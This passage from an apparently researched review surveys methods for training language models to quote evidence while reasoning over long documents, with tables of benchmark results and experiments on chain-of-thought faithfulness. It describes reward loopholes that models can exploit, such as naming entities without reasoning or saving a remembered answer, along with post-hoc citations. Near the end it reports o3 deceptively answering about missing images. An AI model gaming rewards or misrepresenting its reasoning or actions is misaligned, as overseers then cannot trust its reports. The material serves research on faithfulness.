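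To teach the format, Jin and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 write example traces for questions from MuSiQue and from CARE's version of HotpotQA, and kept only the traces that passed all four checks. They then hid each question's original context inside unrelated novels and journal articles, so the training inputs reached 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. The student models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, first learned from these examples and then trained with the reward.

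The table shows what each step added. LongBench is a collection of question sets, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue. LV-Eval varies the context length from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The scores are average F1.

| Training | LongBench, 4B | LongBench, 8B | LV-Eval, 4B | LV-Eval, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 56.0 | 37.7 | 44.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 54.1 | 57.0 | 39.3 | 47.3 |
| With format and answer rewards | 54.8 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 48.1 |
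| With traceability added | 54.4 | 56.5 | 40.9 | 47.3 |
| With answerability added | 55.3 | 58.4 | 41.9 | 49.1 |

Adding the traceability reward without the answerability test lowered the LongBench average for both models. It also lowered the 8B model's score on LV-Eval, though it raised the 4B model's by 1.1 points. This reward may encourage safe but incomplete quotations, because a quotation can come from the right facts and still leave out the part that answers the question. Adding the answerability test as well raised all four averages above those for format and answer rewards alone, by a modest 0.5 to 2.1 points. Jin and colleagues didn't test answerability without traceability, so the traceability reward may contribute nothing.

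On LongBench, REFACT-trained models quoted less than CARE-trained ones, and their quotations matched the labelled evidence better. The 4B model restated an average of 9 facts per trace with REFACT and 32 with CARE, and its F1 was slightly higher with REFACT (45.2 against 44.0). The 8B model restated 7 facts with REFACT and 25 with CARE, and the difference in F1 was larger (51.0 against 45.1).

The answer to one question is the body of water near the birthplace of George Mills, an English footballer born in Deptford, London. The untrained model found that Deptford is on the south bank of the Thames, but then kept searching and changed its answer to Deptford Creek. The REFACT-trained model quoted the birthplace, the sentence about the Thames and a sentence about the Ravensbourne river, but treated the Thames as the more relevant answer.

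The examples probably shortened the traces more than the reward did. The 4B model averaged 401 tokens on LongBench with REFACT, compared with 969 without training, but the reward does not favor shorter traces. LongFaith, an earlier method that also trains models on example traces with citations, reduced the average to 441 tokens without any answerability test.

### A second test of CARE

Jin and colleagues also trained the two Qwen3 models with CARE, which gives an independent check on the method. It hardly helped on ordinary questions. The 4B model's LongBench average fell from 53.0 to 52.3, and the 8B model's rose from 56.0 to 56.2. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the original experiments had found large gains, CARE training left the scores unchanged at 67.6 for the 4B model and 74.4 for the 8B model.

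The most likely reason is that the untrained Qwen3 models, unlike the starting models in CARE's original comparison, already reasoned at length, writing about 1,000 tokens before answering a LongBench question. Much of CARE's original gain on multi-hop questions therefore probably came from reasoning before answering rather than from quoting. Alternatively, the rerun may have been tuned less carefully than the original, as often happens when researchers train a competing method for comparison.

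Results on longer inputs were mixed. On LV-Eval, CARE lowered the 4B model's score by 0.9 points and raised the 8B model's by 2.3. On LongBench v2, a harder multiple-choice test, it lowered their scores by 3.0 and 3.8 points. REFACT didn't improve accuracy on LongBench v2 either. The 4B model scored 27.7 before training and 27.6 after, and the 8B model scored 35.9 before and 35.4 after. However, REFACT reached these scores with far fewer tokens.

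CARE did help on ConFiQA, whose passages contradict well-known facts. The table gives exact match with the passage's answer and the rate of parametric override, both in percent. QA has one false fact, MR has a chain of facts with one false, and MC has a chain in which every fact is false.

| Model | Training | QA match | QA override | MR match | MR override | MC match | MC override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
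| Qwen3-4B | None | 51.9 | 17.1 | 56.6 | 20.7 | 54.4 | 15.7 |
| | CARE | 67.2 | 12.8 | 63.1 | 18.3 | 58.4 | 13.9 |
| | REFACT | 69.0 | 11.6 | 64.5 | 16.2 | 59.2 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 48.4 | 20.8 | 54.5 | 22.3 | 55.5 | 15.8 |
| | CARE | 67.4 | 14.6 | 65.1 | 19.4 | 60.4 | 12.8 |
| | REFACT | 65.6 | 13.1 | 64.2 | 18.2 | 61.9 | 11.7 |

Both methods made the models more faithful, even though neither trains on altered passages. REFACT had the lowest override rate in every column. With the 8B model, however, CARE's exact-match score was higher than REFACT's by 1.8 points on the QA part and 0.9 points on the MR part.

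The gains in exact match overstate the change in faithfulness. On the QA part, CARE raised the 8B model's exact match by 19.0 points but cut its override rate by only 6.2. The other 12.8 points must come from replies that previously matched neither answer. Those replies were probably a mix of misreadings and right answers in the wrong form, such as a full sentence where the scoring expects a name. The paper's separate score for preferring the passage's answer rose by only 3.8 points, from 63.9 to 67.7. The override rate is the clearer sign of faithfulness, and across the two models it fell by 1.8 to 6.2 points with CARE and by 4.1 to 7.7 with REFACT.

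### Scoring evidence by what it makes predictable

REFACT needs labelled supporting facts. LongR, the method of Yu and colleagues, does not, because a small fixed model (Qwen3-4B) scores each quotation. If $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is the average loss per token on quotation $s$ without the question and document, and $\mathcal{L}(s \mid x, c)$ is the loss with them, the quotation earns

$$r(s) = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}(s \mid x, c)}{\mathcal{L}(s)}$$

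A lower loss means the text is easier to predict. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a sentence containing a random identification code scores 0.91 because nobody could guess the code without the document. An irrelevant common-sense sentence scores 0.38 because it was already fairly predictable.

To test whether irrelevant text could outscore the evidence, the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences full of unusual names or numbers into documents. The sentence that answered the question always scored higher, by an average of 0.25 to 0.40. They also put two random codes in one document and asked about each in turn, and the code in question always scored higher. The reward can therefore rank relevant text above irrelevant text, at least in these simple cases. But a response with an irrelevant quotation can still receive a higher reward than a response with no quotation.

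LongR averages the scores of a response's quotations, which discourages padding. Quoting both sentences in the example above would score 0.645, less than the 0.91 for quoting the code alone. But averaging would also lower the reward for including an easily predicted second sentence even if it were necessary for the answer.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with and without the quotation reward, using the same prompt to ask for quoted evidence in both cases. The reward raised the model's LongBench v2 score from 31.8 to 36.2, so the gain does not come simply from asking for quotations. The gain was largest on documents of more than 128,000 tokens, where the score rose from 29.6 to 39.1. When the researchers retested the model trained with the reward using different random seeds, its overall score varied between 35.8 and 37.8, still well above that of the model trained without it.

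MAVEN, the method of Gao and Marttinen, also uses Qwen3-4B for scoring but asks it to predict the right answer instead of the quotation. The value of a set of evidence $E$ for a question $Q$ is the proportional fall in the loss $\ell$ on the right answer:

$$V(Q,E) = \frac{\ell(Q,\varnothing) - \ell(Q,E)}{\ell(Q,\varnothing) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\varnothing$ means no evidence, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two passages have values of 0.05 and 0.10 separately but 0.80 together. If the model adds the weaker passage first, the immediate gain is 0.05. At the end, removing that passage would lower the value from 0.80 to 0.10, so the passage gets a delayed credit of 0.70. MAVEN weights the immediate gain by 0.6 and the delayed credit by 0.4, so the passage's reward is 0.31.

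The method also rewards the model for removing a passage when this makes the right answer easier to predict, and for linking two passages that are more useful together than separately. The training program applies each reward to the words that carried out the action, so a bad addition and a useful removal in the same trace are rewarded differently. A model could in principle earn rewards by adding a misleading passage and then removing it, so Gao and Marttinen limit the model to seven additions and three removals.

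Training Qwen3-30B-A3B on answers alone barely changed its LongBench v2 score, which went from 43.7 to 43.5. A reward for matching the labelled evidence raised the score to 44.6, and MAVEN raised it to 48.8. MAVEN's gains over evidence matching were similar for the two smaller models.

Computing MAVEN's reward requires no labels except the correct answers, although the researchers used evidence labels to select many of the training questions. One weakness is that a passage can make an answer easier to guess without supporting it. A page that repeatedly mentions Warsaw could raise the probability of "Warsaw" even if it never gives Curie's birthplace. Gao and Marttinen warn that the recorded steps may not accurately show how the model reached its answer.

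### Rewarding named entities and stored answers

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, reward a response for naming the people, places and things that link the question to its answer, which is simpler to check. They built 2,815 questions by following links between Wikipedia pages for eight steps, and kept a list of the entities along each path. For distractors, they had a search agent try to answer each question, then collected pages it had opened but not cited. When these ran out, they added pages from its search results that it had not opened.

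A response with a correct answer gets 0.7 for the answer and up to 0.3 for the entities it names. The entity reward is 0.3 times the share of entities the response names, divided by the highest share named by any response in its group. For example, if one correct response names all eight entities and another names four, they earn 1 and 0.85. A response with a wrong answer earns nothing, even if it names every entity.

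Giving the entity reward only to correct answers guards against a model that simply lists names from the text. When Lin and colleagues gave the reward to wrong answers as well, Qwen3-4B's average score on five long-context tests fell from 59.0 to 57.1. LongRLVR got better results by keeping a small evidence reward for wrong answers. The findings are compatible because LongRLVR's reward also penalizes selecting unneeded chunks, whereas the entity reward doesn't directly penalize listing extra names. However, restricting the entity reward means it doesn't help with the hardest questions, because the model gets no credit for partial progress when all its responses are wrong.

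With the same questions and distractors, the entity reward produced higher average scores than an answer-only reward for all three models. The average rose from 53.7 to 59.0 for Qwen3-4B, from 42.9 to 43.8 for an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, and from 62.3 to 63.7 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The distractors also mattered, since the full method brought Qwen3-4B only to 55.7 when randomly chosen pages replaced the agent's. All these scores come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so they are somewhat inflated.

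A model can still get the reward by working out the answer in some other way and then mentioning the expected names. The reward doesn't depend on what the response states about an entity or on whether the steps follow from one another.

*Micro-Macro Retrieval* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces M2R, a method that lets a model search Wikipedia as it reasons and save key results under short labels. While writing its answer, the model looks up these saved results, which places them close to the words that depend on them. The method is based on the idea that models use nearby text more reliably than text from thousands of tokens earlier.

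M2R rewards the F1 score of the final answer, plus a third of the F1 score between the saved notes and the correct answer, plus a tenth of the F1 score between the notes and the final answer. In effect, this rewards saving the answer rather than the evidence for it. A model that remembers the answer "Warsaw" can save that word, look it up again and get the full reward, because the reward doesn't compare the note with a source.

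Feng and colleagues report small gains over ReSearch, which searched the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With Qwen2.5-7B, exact match rose by between 0.6 and 2.2 points on four multi-hop sets. With the 3B model, it rose on three sets and fell by 0.1 on HotpotQA. To test the separate look-ups, the researchers gave the model all its notes at once before it answered. Exact match fell from 24.1% to 23.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. M2R may be more useful when one prompt contains several questions. With three MuSiQue questions at a time, it scored 17.9 and ReSearch scored 14.2.

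### What each reward checks

The table compares these rewards with those of CARE and LongRLVR. All of them also require a right answer for each training question.

| Method | What the evidence reward checks | Further labels | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | The quoted words occur in the context | None for the reward (supporting facts for fine-tuning) | Irrelevant quotations earn full credit |
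| LongRLVR | The listed chunks match the needed ones | Needed chunks | The model can ignore its own list |
| GEAR | The trace shares wording with key evidence and not with distractors | Location of the key evidence | Repeating key text earns credit, and rewording a distractor avoids the penalty |
| REFACT | The quotations come from the supporting facts and are enough for GPT-4o to answer | Supporting facts | GPT-4o may answer from memory |
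| LongR | The question and document make the quotation easier to predict | None | Irrelevant but unusual text can earn credit |
| LongTraceRL | A response with the right answer names the entities in the chain | Entities in the chain | The model can mention names without reasoning from them |
| MAVEN | Each change to the evidence makes the right answer easier to predict | None for the reward | Text can hint at an answer without supporting it |
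| M2R | The saved notes match the right answer and the final answer | None | The model can save an answer it remembered |

The methods can't be ranked by the gains in these studies, because the researchers used different models, training questions and tests. In *LongTraceRL*, for example, Lin and colleagues trained their three models with LongRLVR's data and reward, and the average score rose by 3.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B but fell by 1.8 for the 8B model.

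Training on altered passages would discourage CARE-trained models from answering from memory, and it could also close the loopholes in REFACT and M2R. If a passage were altered to make the expected answer "Kraków", GPT-4o could not recover that answer from a sentence about Paris, and a model that saved "Warsaw" in its notes would get no reward for it. Both methods used ordinary multi-hop questions for training instead. GEAR's synthetic problems are closer to altered passages, since models can't recall their invented facts from memory.

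## Whether the quoted evidence drives the answer

None of these rewards checks whether the answer depends on the quotation or comes from memory. Some researchers investigate this by editing the trace to see whether the answer changes, while others measure or switch off parts of the model as it answers.

### What an edited trace can show

If editing the trace changes the answer, the text of the trace influenced it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have detected the error and used the passage instead. Neither result shows how the model produced the original trace. It may have retrieved "Warsaw" from memory first and then selected a sentence to match.

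*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a stricter standard, with three conditions, for treating the visible trace as the cause of an answer. Changing a relevant step should reliably change the answer. An equal amount of extra text without the relevant content should not help as much. The model's internal states should not settle on the answer before the trace reaches it. None of the experiments below tests all three conditions.

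### Planting flawed reasoning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve openly available reasoning models. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of each model's trace, let the model continue, and compared the result with its ordinary output. They counted only cases in which the planted argument and the model's own reasoning reached different conclusions.

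To pass, a model must give an answer that agrees with its reasoning in each run, or explain the change. The planted argument must also change either the model's answer or the conclusion of its later reasoning. The models passed in 50.3% of cases overall, ranging from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B.

Pass rates were lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%), where the problems come without documents. Two of the seven tasks are closer to native retrieval. The models passed in 51.7% of cases when answering from a biomedical passage and in 57.9% when checking a claim against a table. On the biomedical passages, pass rates ranged from 13.7% for gpt-oss-120b to 81.7% for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models.

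A model can follow the passage and still get a low score. Suppose the planted argument misreads the altered Curie passage and concludes "Paris". A model might reply that the passage gives Kraków, and answer "Kraków" as it did before. This model fails by the paper's formula because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, even though it did the right thing for someone who wants answers based on the passage. Most failures, however, occurred because the model's reasoning and answer no longer matched after the planted argument, for example when the model dropped the argument's conclusion without saying why.

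Reinforcement learning seems to make this worse. Adding it after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that rewards for format and correct answers do not train a model to keep its reasoning consistent with its answer. Part of the drop could also come from models learning to resist bad arguments, which this score can penalize.

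### Easy questions and hard ones

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, instead altered a single step in traces that had led to a right answer, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. An edit might change a 2 to a 7, or confidently assert a wrong option. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

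| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma mostly ignored errors in easy problems and followed them in hard ones. The three sets differ in more than difficulty, so Jia and Mu also compared similar edits. When the edit was a wrong number, Gemma followed it in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. Within MMLU, where the format and the types of edit stay the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

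Automatic scoring exaggerated the effect on BIG-Bench Hard. Two people checked a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the paper's labels. That is still more than the 15% they found on MMLU and the 0% on GSM8K. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length, followed far fewer errors overall and did not show the same steady rise.

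The questions came without supporting documents, so these rates don't carry over to quotations, though the pattern may. If a model depends least on its trace when it could answer without one, quotations should matter least for famous facts such as Curie's birthplace. A true passage about a famous person would then be a poor test of whether quoting helps. For an obscure fact, the model should depend more on what it has quoted, even if the quotation is inaccurate.

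### Editing the trace or erasing the knowledge

Instead of changing the trace, researchers can remove knowledge from the model's weights, a procedure called *unlearning*. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compared the two approaches. They edited traces by cutting them short, inserting a mistake, rewording them, or replacing them with filler such as dots. Separately, they made the model unlearn the knowledge behind each step and checked whether its answer changed. (Their "contextual faithfulness" refers to the edits, not to following a supplied text.)

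They then trained three small models to prefer traces that scored well on one measure, and checked whether their scores on the others improved. Training on an editing measure improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 comparisons, and training on the unlearning score improved the editing measures in 47 of 55. The editing measures agreed less well with one another. Training on one improved another in only 96 of 144 comparisons, so a trace that passes one editing test may fail another. The gains were also small. On the science questions, training on the best editing measure raised the unlearning score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

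These questions tested elementary science and logic. None involved a long document or a passage that contradicted the model's knowledge, so the study doesn't measure whether a quotation matters. Its unlearning test would also need the opposite interpretation when the model is given a passage. In the study, if unlearning changes the answer, the trace counts as faithful because it stated knowledge that the model used. But if researchers erased a model's knowledge of Curie's birthplace, gave it the unaltered passage, and it still answered "Warsaw", that would be good evidence that it had used the passage.

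### When the trace and the passage disagree

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, did use supplied passages. They took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and edited a copy of each passage so that the copy supported a different answer. A model wrote a reasoning trace from one version, and the researchers swapped in the other version before the model answered. In one case, Gemma4-E4B reasoned from a passage that gave a false birthplace for the television host Jimmy Fallon, then received the original passage before answering.

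The researchers asked for the answer in two ways. In *continuation*, the old trace sits in the model's own reasoning, and the model answers immediately after it. In a *separate call*, reasoning is turned off, and the model gets a new request containing the question, the old trace and the passage, in that order. The table shows how often the answer followed the current passage.

| Model | HotpotQA, continuation (%) | HotpotQA, separate call (%) | MuSiQue, continuation (%) | MuSiQue, separate call (%) |
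|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | 78.0 | 11.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | 74.2 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 60.1 | 10.7 | 40.7 |

Continuation is closer to how reasoning models normally answer. In that setting, every model repeated the old trace's conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of conflicts, despite contrary evidence in the prompt. The order of the passage and the trace explains part of the difference between continuation and the separate call. For Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, putting the passage before the trace in the separate call closed 60% to 91% of the gap.

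Deleting the trace, the simplest possible edit, would not have shown how differently the two arrangements handled disagreement between the trace and the passage. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, the trace added the same 4.7 points of accuracy under both arrangements when it agreed with the passage.

Telling the model to check the trace against the passage didn't help either. With that instruction, Qwen3-14B followed the current HotpotQA passage in 12.9% of conflicts, compared with 14.1% without it. When it reasoned from scratch, with the old trace presented as notes that might be wrong, it followed the passage in 86.6% of conflicts.

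Most of a trace's value was in its last line, which alone kept exact match within 2.0 points of the full trace for two Qwen3 models. A summary of the key sentences from the passage did about as well as the trace on HotpotQA and 2.2 to 2.7 points better on MuSiQue. This suggests that the right quotations can replace the model's own reasoning on such questions, which is encouraging for native retrieval. But the researchers picked those sentences using the dataset's labels, and a model has to find them itself.

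Li and colleagues kept only items for which each trace stated the answer its own passage supported. This excluded traces in which the model had already overridden the passage, which are the cases that matter most for parametric override. The traces were also short, averaging 68 tokens for Qwen3-14B. The results show that the conclusion in a trace strongly affects the answer, but not that the evidence produced the conclusion.

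### Changing only the quotation

In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the right answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, leaving the full evidence in the prompt. Across four Qwen3 models, between 27.5% and 41.8% of the edited traces led the model to give that title as its answer. This came close to editing a quotation, but the edit changed the trace's conclusion as well as any quoted evidence, so the model may have just copied the conclusion.

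A more direct test would change only the quotation. With the altered Curie passage, researchers could replace "Kraków" with "Gdańsk" inside the quoted sentence, delete the rest of the trace, and let the model continue. An answer of "Gdańsk" would show that the model relied on its quotation. "Kraków" would suggest it had gone back to the passage, and "Warsaw" would suggest it had used its memory.

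The earlier experiment by Qiu and colleagues showed that copied passages, together with the model's memory, can be enough to produce an answer. It didn't show that the model needed the passages, so it leaves open whether they drive the answer.

### Citations that move to planted words

Researchers have run a more direct test on citations, the markers that link a sentence in an answer to its source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source the model relied on. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in its source should change the statement or how the model reaches it. A model that writes an answer from memory and then finds a matching source produces a correct but unfaithful citation.

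Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a model five retrieved passages and had it cite one for every sentence of its answer. They then copied four words of that answer into a passage the model had not cited and asked the same question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, citing an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

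Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Without the planted words, the model would have repeated its original answer and citation, so the change must come from those words. The planted words also give the passage some apparent support for the claim, so the new citation is less absurd than it looks. A citation that doesn't move may still be unfaithful.

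Answer-only training didn't help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search models that others had trained from Qwen2.5-7B, including ReSearch, and gave them the same passages. ReSearch's rates were within 2 points of the original model's on all four sets, and another model, R-Search, had higher rates on all four. The study could reliably detect differences of about 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

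These rates don't apply directly to quotations in a trace. A model adds a citation after writing a sentence, whereas a model trained to quote as it reasons copies the evidence before drawing its conclusion. The quotation can therefore affect the answer, but it may not.

### Heads that carry context and heads that carry memory

Researchers can look for the source of an answer by taking measurements inside the model. Attention heads bring in information from earlier words, while feed-forward layers process each word position separately and appear to store much of what the model learned in training.

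Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and asked for the capital. They switched off components and blocked connections in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and found two kinds of attention head in the later layers. *Memory heads* promote the remembered answer, "Paris", and *context heads* promote the one in the prompt, "Rome".

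They then removed heads that favored memory, which raised the average share of answers that followed the context from 50.3% to 88.8% across eight models. Removing heads that favored the context raised the share of answers that relied on memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the intervention changed the answers. But the models date from 2023 or earlier, the false statements were mostly one sentence long, and the researchers didn't measure how removing heads affected the models' other abilities.

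They found that GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time when it received both a true and a false statement about a capital. It appeared to copy the answer from the true statement rather than recall it, but memory may have determined which statement it copied. Similarly, a model might quote a sentence in its reasoning trace because the sentence agrees with what is already in the model's memory.

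Later work found that context heads and memory heads are less distinct than they first appeared. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) compared two kinds of passage, those where only a name had been swapped and those that coherently supported the false answer. Half of the most influential context heads for the first kind acted as memory heads for the second. *Memory vs. Context?* concludes from such findings that intervening on a single head may not reliably steer a model, and adds that the effects of several interventions don't simply add up.

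*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) studies a broader tendency of models to favor words that have appeared in the prompt, and links it to a set of interacting heads. It also faults the earlier method for examining each head separately. If some heads promote any word in the prompt, then activity in a context head doesn't show that the model has understood the passage, or even found the relevant sentence.

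### Feed-forward layers and parametric override

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, looked for signs of override in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B. They measured the share of a layer's neurons that were active, averaged over the words of a response. For layer $l$ with $d$ neurons and a response of $T$ tokens,

$$R^l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\text{number of neurons active at token } i}{d}$$

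In a narrow band of middle-to-late layers, this share was higher for answers that contradicted the passage than for answers that agreed with it. The researchers had identified these answers by asking the model each question several times without the passage, so the contradicting answers were cases in which the model's memory was wrong. Those questions may also have been harder or less familiar, and either difference could affect the activity.

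Huang and colleagues tested for a causal role by switching off the eight layers with the largest difference. This made the contradicting answers less likely, but disabling part of a model tends to lower the probability it gives to most text. The table gives better evidence, with average results on six sets of questions for which the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. The training in the last four rows taught the model to rely on the passage.

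| Version of the model | Gave the passage's answer (%) | Gave the remembered answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Eight chosen layers off, no training | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Training, eight chosen layers off | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Training, random layers off | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| Training, early layers off | 62.3 | 7.2 |

Switching off the chosen layers cut override by more than two-fifths without any training, so these layers seem to contribute to it. After training, switching them off lowered the rate by only another 0.8 points and left the share of correct answers unchanged. Some overrides remained in every version, so these layers are not the only source. Switching off ten or more layers made the model much worse at using the passage.

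Attention and feed-forward layers may both contribute when a model's answer departs from its context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier work that traced this to some attention heads failing to retain information from the context and some feed-forward layers then overwriting it with stored knowledge.

### Why REFACT's lower activity is only a correlation

Jin and colleagues used the same measure to test REFACT, which trains models to quote sufficient evidence as they reason, on passages that contradict well-known facts. Both REFACT-trained models had lower activity in the middle-to-late layers than the original models, and they overrode the passage less often. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the trained models draw less on memory.

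The measurement can't establish that, though it is a reasonable guess. REFACT changes what the model writes as well as how it answers. Its traces are generally shorter and contain marked quotations, and copying a sentence may need less stored knowledge than composing one. If so, average activity would fall even if the final answer still came from memory. Training also changes many parts of the model at once, so the lower activity could be a side effect of those other changes.

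A causal test would be to restore the activity of these layers in a REFACT-trained model and check whether overrides returned. Jin and colleagues didn't do this. They found that REFACT's traces made the right answer easier for the model to predict than other methods' traces did, but a trace that states the answer would have that effect wherever the answer came from.

Such a test matters because an internal signal can predict a behavior well without giving much control over it, as Jia and Mu's experiments show. From Gemma's internal states, they could predict whether the model would ignore an error in its trace with 79.4% accuracy, about 12 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. They then pushed those states along a direction they had found in this way, but in 726 attempts this never made the model follow an error it would otherwise have ignored. Pushing along eight directions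 at once stopped it from following an error in 14 of 57 cases at the strongest setting.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares the model's predictions with and without the passage at each word and favors words that the passage made more likely. For a passage $c$, a question $x$ and the words written so far $y_{<t}$, the probability of the next word $y_t$ is

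$$p(y_t) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \left(\frac{p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and larger values give the passage more influence. Suppose the model reads the altered Curie passage and is choosing among three cities.

| Next word | Without the passage | With the passage | Context-aware decoding, $\alpha = 1$ |
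|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Kraków | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Paris | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

For Kraków, the formula gives 0.30 × (0.30 / 0.02) = 4.5, compared with 0.4 for Warsaw and 0.125 for Paris. Dividing each value by the sum of all three gives the last column. The passage raised Kraków's probability fifteenfold, which was enough to overcome Warsaw's higher probability.

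The method can also amplify a distractor. The passage mentions that Curie moved to Paris. If the model had given Paris a probability of 0.001 without the passage, the score for Paris would be 0.10 × (0.10 / 0.001) = 10, and Paris would become the top answer, with a probability of 67%. The formula gives a word a high score when the passage makes it much more probable, whether or not the passage supports it as an answer.

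In tests by Jin, Cao and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B followed a one-sentence false statement in 53.7% of its answers, and context-aware decoding raised that share to 95.5%. When the false statement was in a longer document, the share rose from 4.0% to 70.6%.

Huang and colleagues tested COIECD, a more recent variant that limits the adjustment based on the model's uncertainty. The table shows its results with Llama-3-8B on ConFiQA, which has false passages, and on their own six datasets, which have true ones.

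| Test | Answer given | Ordinary decoding (%) | COIECD (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, one false fact | Passage's | 26.2 | 71.7 | 78.0 |
| | Remembered | 38.5 | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| ConFiQA, chain of false facts | Passage's | 4.5 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
| | Remembered | 13.5 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Six sets with true passages | Passage's | 63.4 | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| | Remembered | 10.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |

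COIECD greatly increased agreement with false passages but brought no overall gain with true ones. It helped on four of the six sets but lowered the share of right answers from 60.3% to 51.8% on questions about news articles. Fine-tuning did better than COIECD in every row. Even on ConFiQA, preventing override accounts for only part of the gains. On chains of false facts, the passage's answer became 52.6 points more common while the remembered answer became only 3.9 points less common, so most of the gain came from replies that had previously matched neither answer.

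The risks are greater when the passage may be wrong, as in the test of AdaCAD, another variant, described earlier.

These results come from models that don't write long reasoning traces. In a model that quotes as it reasons, the method would probably have less effect after the first quotation, because both predictions are based on the trace so far. Once the trace contains "Marie Curie's birthplace was Kraków", the model can find the answer without the passage, and the two predictions become similar. Measuring what the quotation contributes would require removing it from the trace as well as removing the passage from the prompt.

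## Observations on realistic documents and deployed systems

People who use language models at work mostly give them contracts, accounts and reports, which nobody has altered to contradict well-known facts. Errors in such work more often have ordinary causes, such as a file that never reached the model or last year's version being included with this year's. Tests with realistic documents measure how often such errors happen, but they are usually less informative about the cause.

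### Answers about images that aren't there

If a file is missing, any answer about its contents must come from somewhere else. OpenAI tested how models respond in this situation by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025), the earlier reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the nonexistent images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

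OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports this result alongside two similar ones. The table gives the percentage of responses classed as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 (%) | GPT-5 with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions with the images removed | 87 | 9 |
| Web questions with broken browsing tools | 61 | 11 |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47 | 17 |

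Training probably explains much of the improvement. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks it could not complete, including requests with important content removed and searches with disabled tools, and rewarded it for reporting the problem. All three tests closely resemble that training. On AbstentionBench, a broader set that includes vague and unanswerable questions, GPT-5 recognized 53% of the cases in which it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. GPT-5 therefore seems to have learned to detect missing files much better than unanswerable questions. A missing image is also easier to detect than a missing sentence, like those Zhang and colleagues cut from their passages.

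If a model answers a question about a chart it wasn't given, it can't have misread the chart. It may remember the published paper, or it may guess from the question, since asking which of two curves ends higher already limits the possible answers. The test doesn't distinguish remembering from guessing.

In conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI found much lower deception rates of 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The 86.7% figure therefore describes o3's behavior when an image was missing, not its error rate in ordinary use. Both models are also more than a year old.

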